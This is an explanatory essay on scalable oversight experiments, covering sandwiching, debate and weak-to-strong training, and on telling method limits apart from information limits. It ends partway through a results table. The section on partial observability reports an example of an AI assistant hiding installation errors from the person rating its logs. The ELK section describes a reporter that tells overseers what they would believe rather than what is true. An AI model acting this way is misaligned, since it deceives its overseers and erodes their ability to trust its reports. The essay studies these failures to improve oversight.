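# Separating method limits from information limits in scalable oversight experiments

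## Two explanations for a failed oversight experiment

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. Supervision includes labels, reward signals and critiques, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call for supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The problem arises from training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether such code does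 what the user asked or whether it is safe to run.

Researchers cannot grade an oversight technique on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they run small versions of the problem on questions whose answers they know and hide those answers from the overseer. The overseer is a weaker person or model whose judgments supervise a stronger model, the student. The signal is everything the overseer produces that could be useful, including labels, verdicts, stated confidence and explanations. The method is the procedure that produces or uses the signal, such as a training loss, a filter that removes doubtful labels, or the rules of a debate.

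In many of these experiments, the student ends up better than its overseer but well below what it could do with correct supervision, or the overseer gets help and still picks wrong answers. The method may have wasted a good enough signal, or the signal may have held too little information for any method to succeed. More work on algorithms can fix a wasteful method, but a poor signal calls for a better overseer, more evidence or some outside source of truth.

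### Three experimental set-ups

Cotra introduced sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another group, the experts. They then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program have to get a coding model to perform as well as it did after software engineers trained it. The experts must take no part in the non-experts' training process. In the version that Bowman and colleagues set out, the non-experts keep working until they believe they have succeeded, and only then do the experts compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. Expert judgment is the upper bound on the quality of the signal. Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment was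 simpler, because participants chatted with an assistant that nobody retrained, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker overseer, called the judge, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training game in which each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To measure what the opponent contributes, experimenters need to compare debate with a version that has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as this baseline. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, while the judge asks questions. Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces an expert that may be misleading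 them. Because a consultant that has to defend an answer it would reject can make debate look good by comparison, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the consultant argue for its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tests a judge that answers with no help. Debate tasks also differ in what the judge can see. In a hidden-evidence task, the debaters can read a source, often a short story, that the judge cannot. In a visible-evidence task, such as checking a program, the judge sees everything the debaters see.

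Weak-to-strong training replaces the human overseer with a small model. Burns and colleagues fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the true-label ceiling, which they write should correspond to "everything the strong model knows". They hope that a large model gains a good grasp of many tasks in pretraining, so that the labels only need to elicit an ability it already has.

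### One item, from truth to behavior

Suppose a model has written a function that should return the median of a list of numbers, and an overseer has to judge whether it works. In fact, the function returns the wrong number for lists of even length. The overseer's evidence consists of the code, the model's explanation and two test runs, both of which happen to use lists of odd length. The overseer is about 65% confident that the function works and labels it "correct". A training method then uses this label, along with thousands of others, to adjust the student. Later, the student has to accept or reject another function with the same flaw.

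Information can be lost at any step between the evidence and the recorded label. If the overseer had seen only the two test runs, the broken function would have looked the same as a working one, and no amount of thought could have told them apart. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where debating heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin. In our example, the code shows the flaw but the overseer misses it, so the information is in the evidence but doesn't reach the judgment. The form then records the overseer's 65% confidence as "correct", the same label it would record for certainty. This last loss is easy to avoid by recording the overseer's probability. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) does this with soft labels, and the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates report a probability under a scoring rule that rewards honest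 reporting.

Once the overseer has produced the labels, the method can waste the information left in them. It may weigh a 65% label as heavily as a 99% one, or keep training until the student has learned the overseer's mistakes along with the task, which a plain imitation objective rewards. But even if the label on the median function is wrong, the student has probably seen many median functions in pretraining, and a method that lets it disagree with the label may still get the right behavior. An overseer who is right 70% of the time therefore does not cap the student at 70%, because the method can draw on what the student already knows as well as on the labels.

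How much of the truth a model can recover from an overseer's labels depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the overseer makes. A 2025 post that shares its title with Burns and colleagues' paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares training on weak labels to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader gets past the typos because they fall anywhere and the surrounding text corrects them. But if the textbook's author believes a mile is 1.5 kilometers and uses that figure in every exercise, further chapters will not help, and a diligent reader will learn the mistake. The typos are random error, which is independent of the item and averages out over many labels. The false conversion is systematic error, which follows a pattern, so more labels from the same overseer repeat it. A reader who already knows the length of a mile will still notice the false figure, so systematic error does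 not by itself make the truth unrecoverable.

Irving and colleagues recognized this distinction in 2018, when they remarked that a model trained directly on human answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors. The mistakes in Burns and colleagues' weak labels depend on the item, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Systematic error does further damage when a judge's verdict is the reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge wrongly approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) focused on that failure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

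The chain gives exact definitions of three possible causes of a shortfall. An experiment has hit an information limit when no method could reach the target using this overseer's signal and what the student already knows. It has hit a method limit when the signal would have been enough but the method used did not exploit it. It has hit a student limit when the student would fail even with perfect supervision, for example because it cannot follow code well enough to work out what happens on a list of even length. Theory points to a similar division, since in the error bounds of *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective.

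Researchers already explain disappointing results in roughly these terms, often on thin evidence. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, tried several changes to weak-to-strong training and found no consistent gain. It suggested that the plain version may already bring out nearly everything the student knows. That could be right, but a few failed variants are weak support for it, since the next one might work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried correcting weak labels with the student's own preferences between two answers. This brought no measurable gain on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, because the preferences they found were too faint to correct much. They suspected that the problem was how they had asked, rather than what the student knew, because they had requested only a one-token choice between A and B and had not let the model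 reason first.

### One score, three causes

The usual score in weak-to-strong work is performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues define it as the student's gain over the overseer, divided by the gap between the overseer and the true-label ceiling:

PGR = (student − overseer) / (true-label ceiling − overseer)

A student no better than its overseer has a PGR of 0, and a student that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1. If the overseer is right on 70% of test items, the student is right on 75%, and the student would have reached 90% with correct labels, PGR is (75 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.25. Any of the three limits could account for the missing three quarters of the gap.

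Suppose 30% of the overseer's labels are wrong and the errors are all random. Given enough items, a method that lets the errors cancel would bring the student close to 90% accuracy. If the student instead stops at 75% because the researchers trained it for too many passes and it memorized individual wrong labels, the shortfall is a method limit.

The same 75% can come from an overseer whose mistakes are mostly systematic. Suppose 5 of the 30 points of error are random slips and the other 25 come from a mistaken rule, such as approving any function that passes its tests on odd-length lists. Suppose also that nothing in the student's pretraining or the overseer's stated confidence reveals the mistake. The student averages out the slips, learns the rule, and scores 75%, and no other method would have a basis for doing better. (The 25 points then include the items the student would get wrong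 even if trained on correct labels.) The attainable ceiling, meaning the best score any method could reach with the given signal, is 75% here, while the true-label ceiling is still 90%. Researchers can measure the true-label ceiling by training on correct labels, but they usually do not know the attainable ceiling.

A student limit should not affect the formula's result, because the true-label ceiling already reflects what the student can do, and the calculation excludes the 10 points between 90% and perfect accuracy. It does affect the result when the ceiling comes from a more favorable training run. If the researchers measured 90% after training on 20,000 correct labels but gave the student only 1,000 of the overseer's, then 1,000 correct labels might also have produced 75%. In that case, the overseer's mistakes would not have lowered the student's accuracy, because the student cannot learn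 the task from so few examples, even correct ones. Researchers can have good reasons for unequal runs. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and used only half of each batch for solving problems, so the model improved more slowly.

### What the experiment holds fixed

Whether a failure is due to the method or the information depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In weak-to-strong training, the labels the small model has already produced are fixed, so the failure is due to the method if another way of using them would have produced a better student. Trying a new loss or filter changes only the method, while asking the small model for its confidence or adding clean labels (a small set the researchers know to be correct) changes the information.

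The median function example shows that the same problem can be a method limit or an information limit, depending on a person's role in the experiment. The overseer was 65% sure, but the form allowed only "correct" or "incorrect". Losing that doubt contributes to an information limit for someone who receives the finished labels, but it is a fault of method for whoever designed the form. Cotra's list of ways to help non-experts includes both kinds of repair. Models that explain technical terms or summarize papers would improve the workers' judgments, whereas separating good judgments from noise makes better use of those the workers have already given.

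The information limit needs a separate definition for debate because the protocol changes what the judge knows. If an experimenter treated the verdicts as fixed, as weak-to-strong experiments treat labels, a wrong verdict that a better argument would have prevented would count as missing information. In debate, the information limit is the best verdict this judge could reach on any transcript the debaters could produce while both argue to win. Without the condition that both argue to win, the definition would be useless, because a dishonest debater could concede and give the judge the right answer.

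Irving and colleagues describe a case in which the right protocol lets a judge check a claim far beyond the judge's own ability. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract. From examples like this and an analogy with complexity theory, Irving and colleagues conclude that debate could in principle leave the models' capacity and training, and not the supervisory signal, as the only limits. The argument assumes that both debaters play optimally, and they offer it only as an analogy.

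In hidden-evidence tasks, the rules of the debate set the information limit quite directly. Michael and colleagues' judges could not read the story, and a round of debate could reveal about 1.8% of it on average. As Michael and colleagues point out, unlimited rounds would let the debaters reveal the whole story and remove the judge's disadvantage, so the judge received a small penalty for each extra round. Allowing longer quotations would have raised the information limit without changing the judge, the debaters or the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) places its judges between a naive judge, which sees only the question and the possible answers, and an expert judge, which reads the full text. The expert judge's score is a useful reference point, but it need not equal the information limit. A transcript, capped at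 900 words, may be too short to convey everything the story does, but it may also direct a judge to a passage that the same judge would have overlooked in the full text.

In a visible-evidence task, the judge has all the necessary evidence from the start, in the program and the proposed answer, but has difficulty seeing what it implies. A debater can help by pointing to something the judge can check. For the median function, the debater would only need to suggest trying it on a list of four numbers.

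## When no method could recover the truth from the labels

Random errors average out over many labels, but systematic errors do not, so two overseers who are both right 70% of the time can set very different limits on what a student can learn from their labels. Probability and information theory can quantify this difference exactly.

### What random error costs

Suppose an overseer checks functions of which half work and half do not, and gives the wrong label with probability η, independently each time. Before seeing a label, a learner lacks exactly one bit of information about a function, which is the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. After seeing the label, the learner's remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy of the error rate:

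H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂ (1 − η)

For η = 0.3, the uncertainty remaining after a label is about 0.88 bits, so each label supplies 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12 bits. An overseer who chose labels by tossing a coin would supply no information.

If the overseer, who is right 70% of the time, labels the same function 11 times, making independent mistakes each time, the majority is wrong only if at least six labels are wrong. The binomial probability of that is 7.8%, so majority voting raises accuracy to 92%.

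To see how the number of labels grows with the error rate, write "works" as +1 and "broken" as −1. The labels on a working function then average 1 − 2η in the long run, which is 0.4 when η = 0.3. The majority goes wrong only if chance drags the average of n labels from there to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

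P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−n (1 − 2η)² / 2)

so 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2η)² labels are enough to bring the chance of error down to δ.

| Error rate η | Bits per label | 1 / (1 − 2η)² | Labels that suffice for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 6.25 | 58 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 25 | 231 |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.49 | 0.0003 | 2,500 | 23,026 |

A cleverer way of combining the labels would not escape this growth. Near one half, the information per label is about 0.72 × (1 − 2η)² bits, so it shrinks as fast as the required number of labels rises. Random error therefore makes the truth more expensive, and puts it out of reach only when η is exactly one half. (An overseer who is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, provided someone knows to reverse the labels.)

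Training runs rarely have 11 labels for each item, but a student learning a rule can pool labels across items. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a learner has to find which of d input bits determine a parity (whether an odd or even number of them are ones). It learns from worked solutions, all from one source, in which each step is wrong with probability η. For any fixed η below one half, the learner can identify the right bits by their correlation with the steps, and the number of solutions it needs grows only logarithmically with d.

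### When the mistakes repeat

If the overseer approves every function that passes its tests on odd-length lists, asking again produces the same label. Eleven repeats contain no more information than one, so their majority vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single label.

Groups of AI judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each judge was wrong on roughly a third of the 1,000 items. If the judges had made mistakes independently, after allowing for some items being harder than others, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced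 less than one such item.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

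Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation, not the aggregation algorithm. Two established alternatives to simple voting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. One of them infers each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement. This is good evidence about those two methods, but it doesn't prove that no method could do better. Kohli cites a 2025 method that models the correlations directly and reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Also, the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were drawn from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

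### What the labels can add

Information theory does have a result that covers every method at once. Let T be the truth the student should learn, L the overseer's labels and S the trained student. The mutual information I(T; L) is the number of bits by which the labels reduce uncertainty about the truth. If the student can learn about T only through L, the data processing inequality holds:

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; L)

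Filtering, reweighting or averaging the labels can preserve the information in them or lose some of it, but cannot add any. The condition fails for a pretrained student, because it also has its prior knowledge, K. The inequality then limits only what training on the labels adds to that knowledge, I(T; S | K) ≤ I(T; L | K), and the total available to a method is

I(T; L, K) = I(T; K) + I(T; L | K)

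Fano's inequality turns missing information into a minimum error rate. If the truth is one of M rules, all equally likely before anyone consults K or L, then

P(wrong rule) ≥ 1 − (I(T; L, K) + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If the labels carry 4 bits and the student knows nothing relevant, any method will pick the wrong rule at least 1 − 5/10, or 50%, of the time. If pretraining has supplied 3 more bits, the minimum error rate drops to 20%. If pretraining has narrowed the field to 16 rules, 4 bits from the labels could be enough to identify the right one, and the minimum is zero.

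The same inequality gives different results for independent and repeated errors. Labels with independent errors at a rate of 30% supply at most 0.12 bits each, so a student with no prior knowledge needs at least 72 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the right rule among 1,024. As more of these labels are added, the lower bound on the student's chance of error falls to zero. If the overseer repeats the same mistakes, further labels may add no information, leaving the bound unchanged.

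Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies Fano's inequality to human feedback. In Cao's model, what a person wants first becomes an internal judgment, and the person then expresses that judgment as feedback. Each stage has a limited capacity, meaning the most information it can carry in a given context. By the data processing inequality, the two together can carry no more than the narrower one. Cao assumes M equally likely targets, each with its own right action. The learner's loss is at most ε when its action fits the target and at least ε + Δ when it does not. With C as the average capacity, measured in the same units as the logarithms, the expected loss obeys

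loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. In a plain classification task, ε is 0 and Δ is 1, which gives Fano's bound again. A person whose feedback carries 4 bits about 1,024 possible targets leaves an error rate of at least 50%.

Cao argues from this that more labels alone cannot get below the bound. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the learner receives only one message about each target and that every new example comes with a new target. If a person's goal stays the same over several independent messages, their information can add up, and in the 4-bit example three messages could be enough to remove the bound. The bound is also trivial for a single yes/no question, because its right-hand side cannot be positive when M = 2. The model also leaves out the prior knowledge that weak-to-strong training relies on, since its learner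 starts with no idea which target applies. Cao did not measure anyone's capacity, so the model shows how a limit could arise but not where a real overseer would reach it.

Capacity also does not measure whether anyone can interpret the labels. An overseer who reverses every label has a perfect channel by this measure, because a learner who knows about the reversal can recover every answer. Fano's inequality holds even for a learner who knows exactly how the overseer errs. Researchers and students usually do not know how the overseer errs, so even highly informative labels can be ambiguous to them.

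### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose rules A and B disagree on a fraction D of all items, and the overseer would produce the same labels whichever rule were true. On each item where the rules disagree, any answer the student gives is wrong under at least one of them. The student's error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least D, so the larger one is at least D/2. More labels do not help, because they would be the same under both rules.

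*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) develops this argument for labels that a language model produces from an ambiguous instruction. If the instruction is to mark comments as toxic or safe, the model might count sarcasm as toxic when the person who wrote the instruction meant only literal insults. If 10% of the comments are sarcastic and the labels do not reveal which reading is right, the worst-case error is at least 5% no matter how many labels are collected. This minimum depends on how often the readings disagree, whereas in older theories of malicious label noise it shrinks to zero as the share of corrupted labels does. An overseer can therefore be accurate on average and still give no help on the items that matter.

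This minimum error is a worst case over both readings, so a student whose pretraining favors the intended reading can do better. It is also hard to measure for a real judge. When Anahtarci tested a small Qwen model, the procedure certified a positive minimum error for one prompt but not for a paraphrase of it.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, constructed a case in which the ambiguity reverses the right decision. Every item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the task is to predict a number. In the "plus" world the correct number is ½u + v, and in the "minus" world it is −(½u + v). There are two weak supervisors, whose predictions are the same in both worlds:

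Supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

Supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The student can represent u and z but not v, so training it on a supervisor's predictions removes the v term. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
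| Student trained on correct labels | 1 | 1 |

In both worlds, the student drops supervisor 1's v term. This makes its predictions worse than the supervisor's in the plus world, where the term is right, and better in the minus world, where the term has the wrong sign. A researcher without correct labels would see the same inputs, predictions and trained students in both worlds. Li and Cai prove that any procedure for deciding whether training on supervisor 1 helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

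The best way to combine the supervisors is just as uncertain. The best mix gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the plus world and 3/8 in the minus world. Using the right mix for each world reduces the student's error to 2. An even split gives an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai show that no way of choosing the weights can guarantee a lower error.

A student that ignored both supervisors and predicted zero for every item would have an error of 1.25 in either world, which beats every mix. No method could guarantee a lower error here, because the two possible truths are exact opposites and moving a prediction toward one moves it away from the other. The attainable ceiling in this example therefore corresponds to an error of 1.25 in the worse world, while the true-label ceiling corresponds to an error of 1, and only further information can close that gap.

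Adding more supervisors and comparing them would not necessarily help. Li and Cai point out that disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not the error they all share. If the truth shifted by some amount and every supervisor's error shifted by the opposite amount, all the predictions would stay the same. In Kohli's panel, for example, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, but there was no way to tell from the votes which items they had got wrong.

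### How many clean labels it takes

In Li and Cai's example, one noise-free clean label would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, because their correct numbers have opposite signs on every item. More generally, the number of clean labels needed depends on how many explanations are still possible and how often they disagree, not on the number of weak labels.

Suppose the only rules still possible for the functions in the earlier example are "approve functions that work" and "approve functions that work on odd-length lists". If the rules disagree on a quarter of all functions, 16 randomly chosen clean labels will miss every disagreement only about 1% of the time. If they disagree on one function in a thousand, even 500 such labels will miss every disagreement about 61% of the time. If researchers can think of both rules, they would do much better to choose functions on which the rules disagree.

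Li and Cai work out the cost when clean labels are themselves noisy. To decide whether training on a given supervisor helps, the number needed grows with σ²/γ², where σ is the size of the noise and γ is the size of the benefit or harm to detect. To choose the weights, the expected loss compared with the best mix is roughly

σ² × d / n

where n is the number of clean labels and d measures how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, however large the student's internal representation is. For nine supervisors and noise of size 1, about 800 clean labels would bring the expected loss down to 0.01 in the worst case. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were themselves trained can reduce d, but researchers rarely know this about language models. The theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their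 training labels, and all the experiments are synthetic, so the formulas are a guide to what drives the cost and should not be used to budget for fine-tuning a language model.

A method can fail even when it has enough clean labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not in general remove the AI judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer of two answers 70% of the time and people do so 50% of the time. Adding 200 human labels to 20,000 AI labels lowers the overall preference only from 70% to 69.8%. Xia and colleagues instead run the AI judge on the pairs that people have labeled, estimate how much the training loss differs between the AI and human labels, and subtract that difference from the loss on the AI-labeled data. In the example, the human labels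 would reveal a bias of about 20 points, give or take sampling error, and the correction would remove most of it. Both methods have the same information available, so the simple mixture fails because of a method limit.

### Overseers who see only part of the situation

Labels can also be ambiguous because two different situations look the same to the overseer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in RLHF. In one of its examples, an AI assistant can install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and a person rates its work by reading the log. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the person cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error. Standard RLHF, which assumes that the person sees everything, rewards the assistant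 for hiding errors if the person isn't suspicious enough.

Part of this is a method limit, since a better algorithm could take the person's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what an algorithm could learn if it knew exactly what the person believes after seeing each log, and had unlimited comparisons. They write G for the return, which is the total value of everything that happens in a run, and B for the table of probabilities that the person assigns to possible runs given each log. The person's choices depend only on B·G, the expected return given what they saw. Another return function G̃ would produce exactly the same choices if and only if

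G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. It must average to zero under the person's beliefs for every log, and it must be possible to produce it by adding up rewards for the individual states in a run. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains anything other than zero, no amount of feedback can determine the goal without further assumptions.

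A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the person giving feedback thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant suppressed them. An algorithm can then learn only 0.1a + 0.9b from the feedback, where a is the value of success with suppression and b is the value of success without it. If this sum is 5, both values could be 5, but a could also be 50 and b could be 0. An algorithm that chose the second pair would train the assistant to hide errors, even though it had modeled the person's beliefs correctly.

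A partial view doesn't always create an information limit. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant installs a package called NumPy, and the log shows nothing both when the installation succeeds and when it never takes place. Because returns must be sums of rewards, the only possible G′ is zero, so the feedback does determine the goal. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated person. The standard algorithm chose the wrong action in all four, while an algorithm that knew the person's beliefs chose the right one in both NumPy cases and one of the two CUDA cases. The goal was ambiguous in both CUDA cases, so the one failure was to be expected, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success to luck.

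In practice nobody knows a person's beliefs exactly. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity, but if there is any, even perfect knowledge of the beliefs would not be enough to determine the return.

The student model may contain information that the overseer lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. To predict the footage after a thief has tampered with the camera, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label.

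Two different reporters fit those labels. A direct translator looks up what the system has represented and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answers wherever people are right, so they have the same training loss. But when a thief fools the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training labels contain any human mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

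The labels do not distinguish between the two reporters, but this need not be an information limit, since the student already has the missing fact. A training method that favored direct translators for some other reason could still succeed. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable or harder to predict, on the theory that a human simulator's answers would vary too little. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which situations would be consistent with the footage and uses the system's internal state as a random seed to choose among them. Its answers vary as much as the reward requires without revealing what happened to the diamond, and it can still be simpler and faster than a direct translator.

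## When a better method would have succeeded

If the student already contains information that the overseer's labels leave out, success depends on whether the training method can use it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case where two standard methods converge on a wrong answer no matter how many labels they get, while a third method finds the right answer from the same material.

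### Separating the task from the overseer's mistakes

Somerstep and colleagues assume that a language model has several "concepts", such as personas, and that each answer comes from one of them. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept but not how it answers under that concept. The learner can sample from a strong, unaligned model, which answers well under every concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions. It also has labels from a weak, aligned model, which gets the proportions right but answers less well.

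Suppose the answers are numbers and there are two concepts. The strong model's answers average 0 under concept A and 10 under concept B. The ideal model would use A for 20% of its answers and B for 80%, so its average answer would be 8. The weak model uses the same proportions, but its answers are 1 too high, averaging 1 under A and 11 under B.

Training the strong model on the weak labels pulls it toward their average, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9. More labels only make the estimate of 9 more precise. Mixing in the unaligned model's own answers does not solve the problem in general, because they are biased too.

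In label refinement, the other standard method, the strong model sees the weak answers as examples and answers the questions again. The new answers are no longer 1 too high, but the strong model has to infer from the examples which concept to use, and it will sometimes infer the wrong one if individual answers vary a lot. If it infers the right concept 90% of the time, it uses B for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the questions, and its answers average 7.4. Refining more labels in the same way does not remove this error either.

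The third method, deconvolution, uses the whole distribution of weak labels instead of interpreting them a few at a time. It first fits a mixture to the strong model's answers and finds components centered on 0 and 10. It then fits a mixture to the weak labels and finds components centered on 1 and 11, in proportions of 20% and 80%. It matches each weak component to the nearest strong one, and combines the strong model's components with the weak model's proportions. The average is now 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is the correct value.

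This works only if the data determine the mixtures uniquely and each weak component is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. If the weak model's answers were 10 too high, its version of A would be centered on 10, and the procedure would wrongly match it to B. When both conditions hold, the labels and the strong model together contain the answer, so the failure of the two standard methods is a method limit.

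Nobody could run the full procedure on a real language model. It requires knowing the mathematical form of each component and estimating its parameters, but for text each component is a distribution over all possible sequences of words. Even for a much simplified model of text, Somerstep and colleagues' proof requires every hidden state to have a token that no other state can produce. They present the procedure as an ideal that shows there is room for improvement.

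One experiment tested a crude version of a better method for teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona. The researchers clustered the base model's answers, picked the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and fine-tuned the model on it. The model learned the persona and stayed accurate. Training on the weak labels made it less accurate, and refinement transferred the persona only partly. This is weak evidence about harder tasks, because the researchers assumed that the base model's answers were a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona.

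### How a student can outperform its teacher

Plain training on weak labels can still produce a student that is better than its overseer. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ overseer's error − misfit

The misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the overseer's labels, and the other two quantities are also mean squared differences. The first condition is that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer. The other two conditions are that the set contains the true function and that training finds the function in the set that best fits the overseer's labels.

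The proof is geometric. The student is the best fit, meaning the point in the set closest to the overseer's predictions. Because the set is convex, the overseer, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the overseer to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

For example, let u, z and v be independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The truth is u, the overseer predicts u + ½z + 2v, and the student can represent u and z but not v. The overseer's error is ¼ + 4 = 4.25. The student's best fit to the labels is u + ½z, which has a misfit of 4 and an error of 0.25. The student drops the overseer's 2v mistake because it cannot represent v, but it still copies the ½z mistake. A more flexible student that could also represent v would copy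 both.

In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, on both synthetic and real data, the student's gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels, but it is an unreliable sign of progress, because a large misfit can also mean that the student is unable to represent part of the truth. In the plus world of Li and Cai's example, the student dropped the v term and got worse, because v was part of the right answer there.

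A student that can represent the overseer's mistakes may still learn the truth first. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a classification task in which some items contain only an easy clue, some only a hard clue, and some both. The overseer is a linear network that can use only the easy clues, so it guesses at random on items with only a hard clue. It correctly labels the items with both clues, and from these the student, a two-layer network, can learn what the hard clues mean.

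Oh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the student at some point early in training predicts the true label of every training item, including those the overseer labeled wrongly. In their simulation, 30% of the items had only a hard clue, and the overseer was right on 85.1% of test items. A student trained on 20,000 of the overseer's labels soon reached almost perfect test accuracy. With further training, it fitted more of the wrong labels and its test accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues have no proof of this later decline, but they suggest it happens because, once the student has fitted the correct labels, the wrong ones produce most of the remaining loss and come to dominate the updates.

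This is a clear case of a method limit, since the labels and the student stay the same and only the stopping point changes. The formula for the right stopping point depends on how strong and how common the clues are, which a researcher would not normally know, so finding it in practice might take some clean labels.

Oh and colleagues also trained students for a fixed 300 passes on altered images of handwritten digits:

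| Training labels | Overseer's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% |

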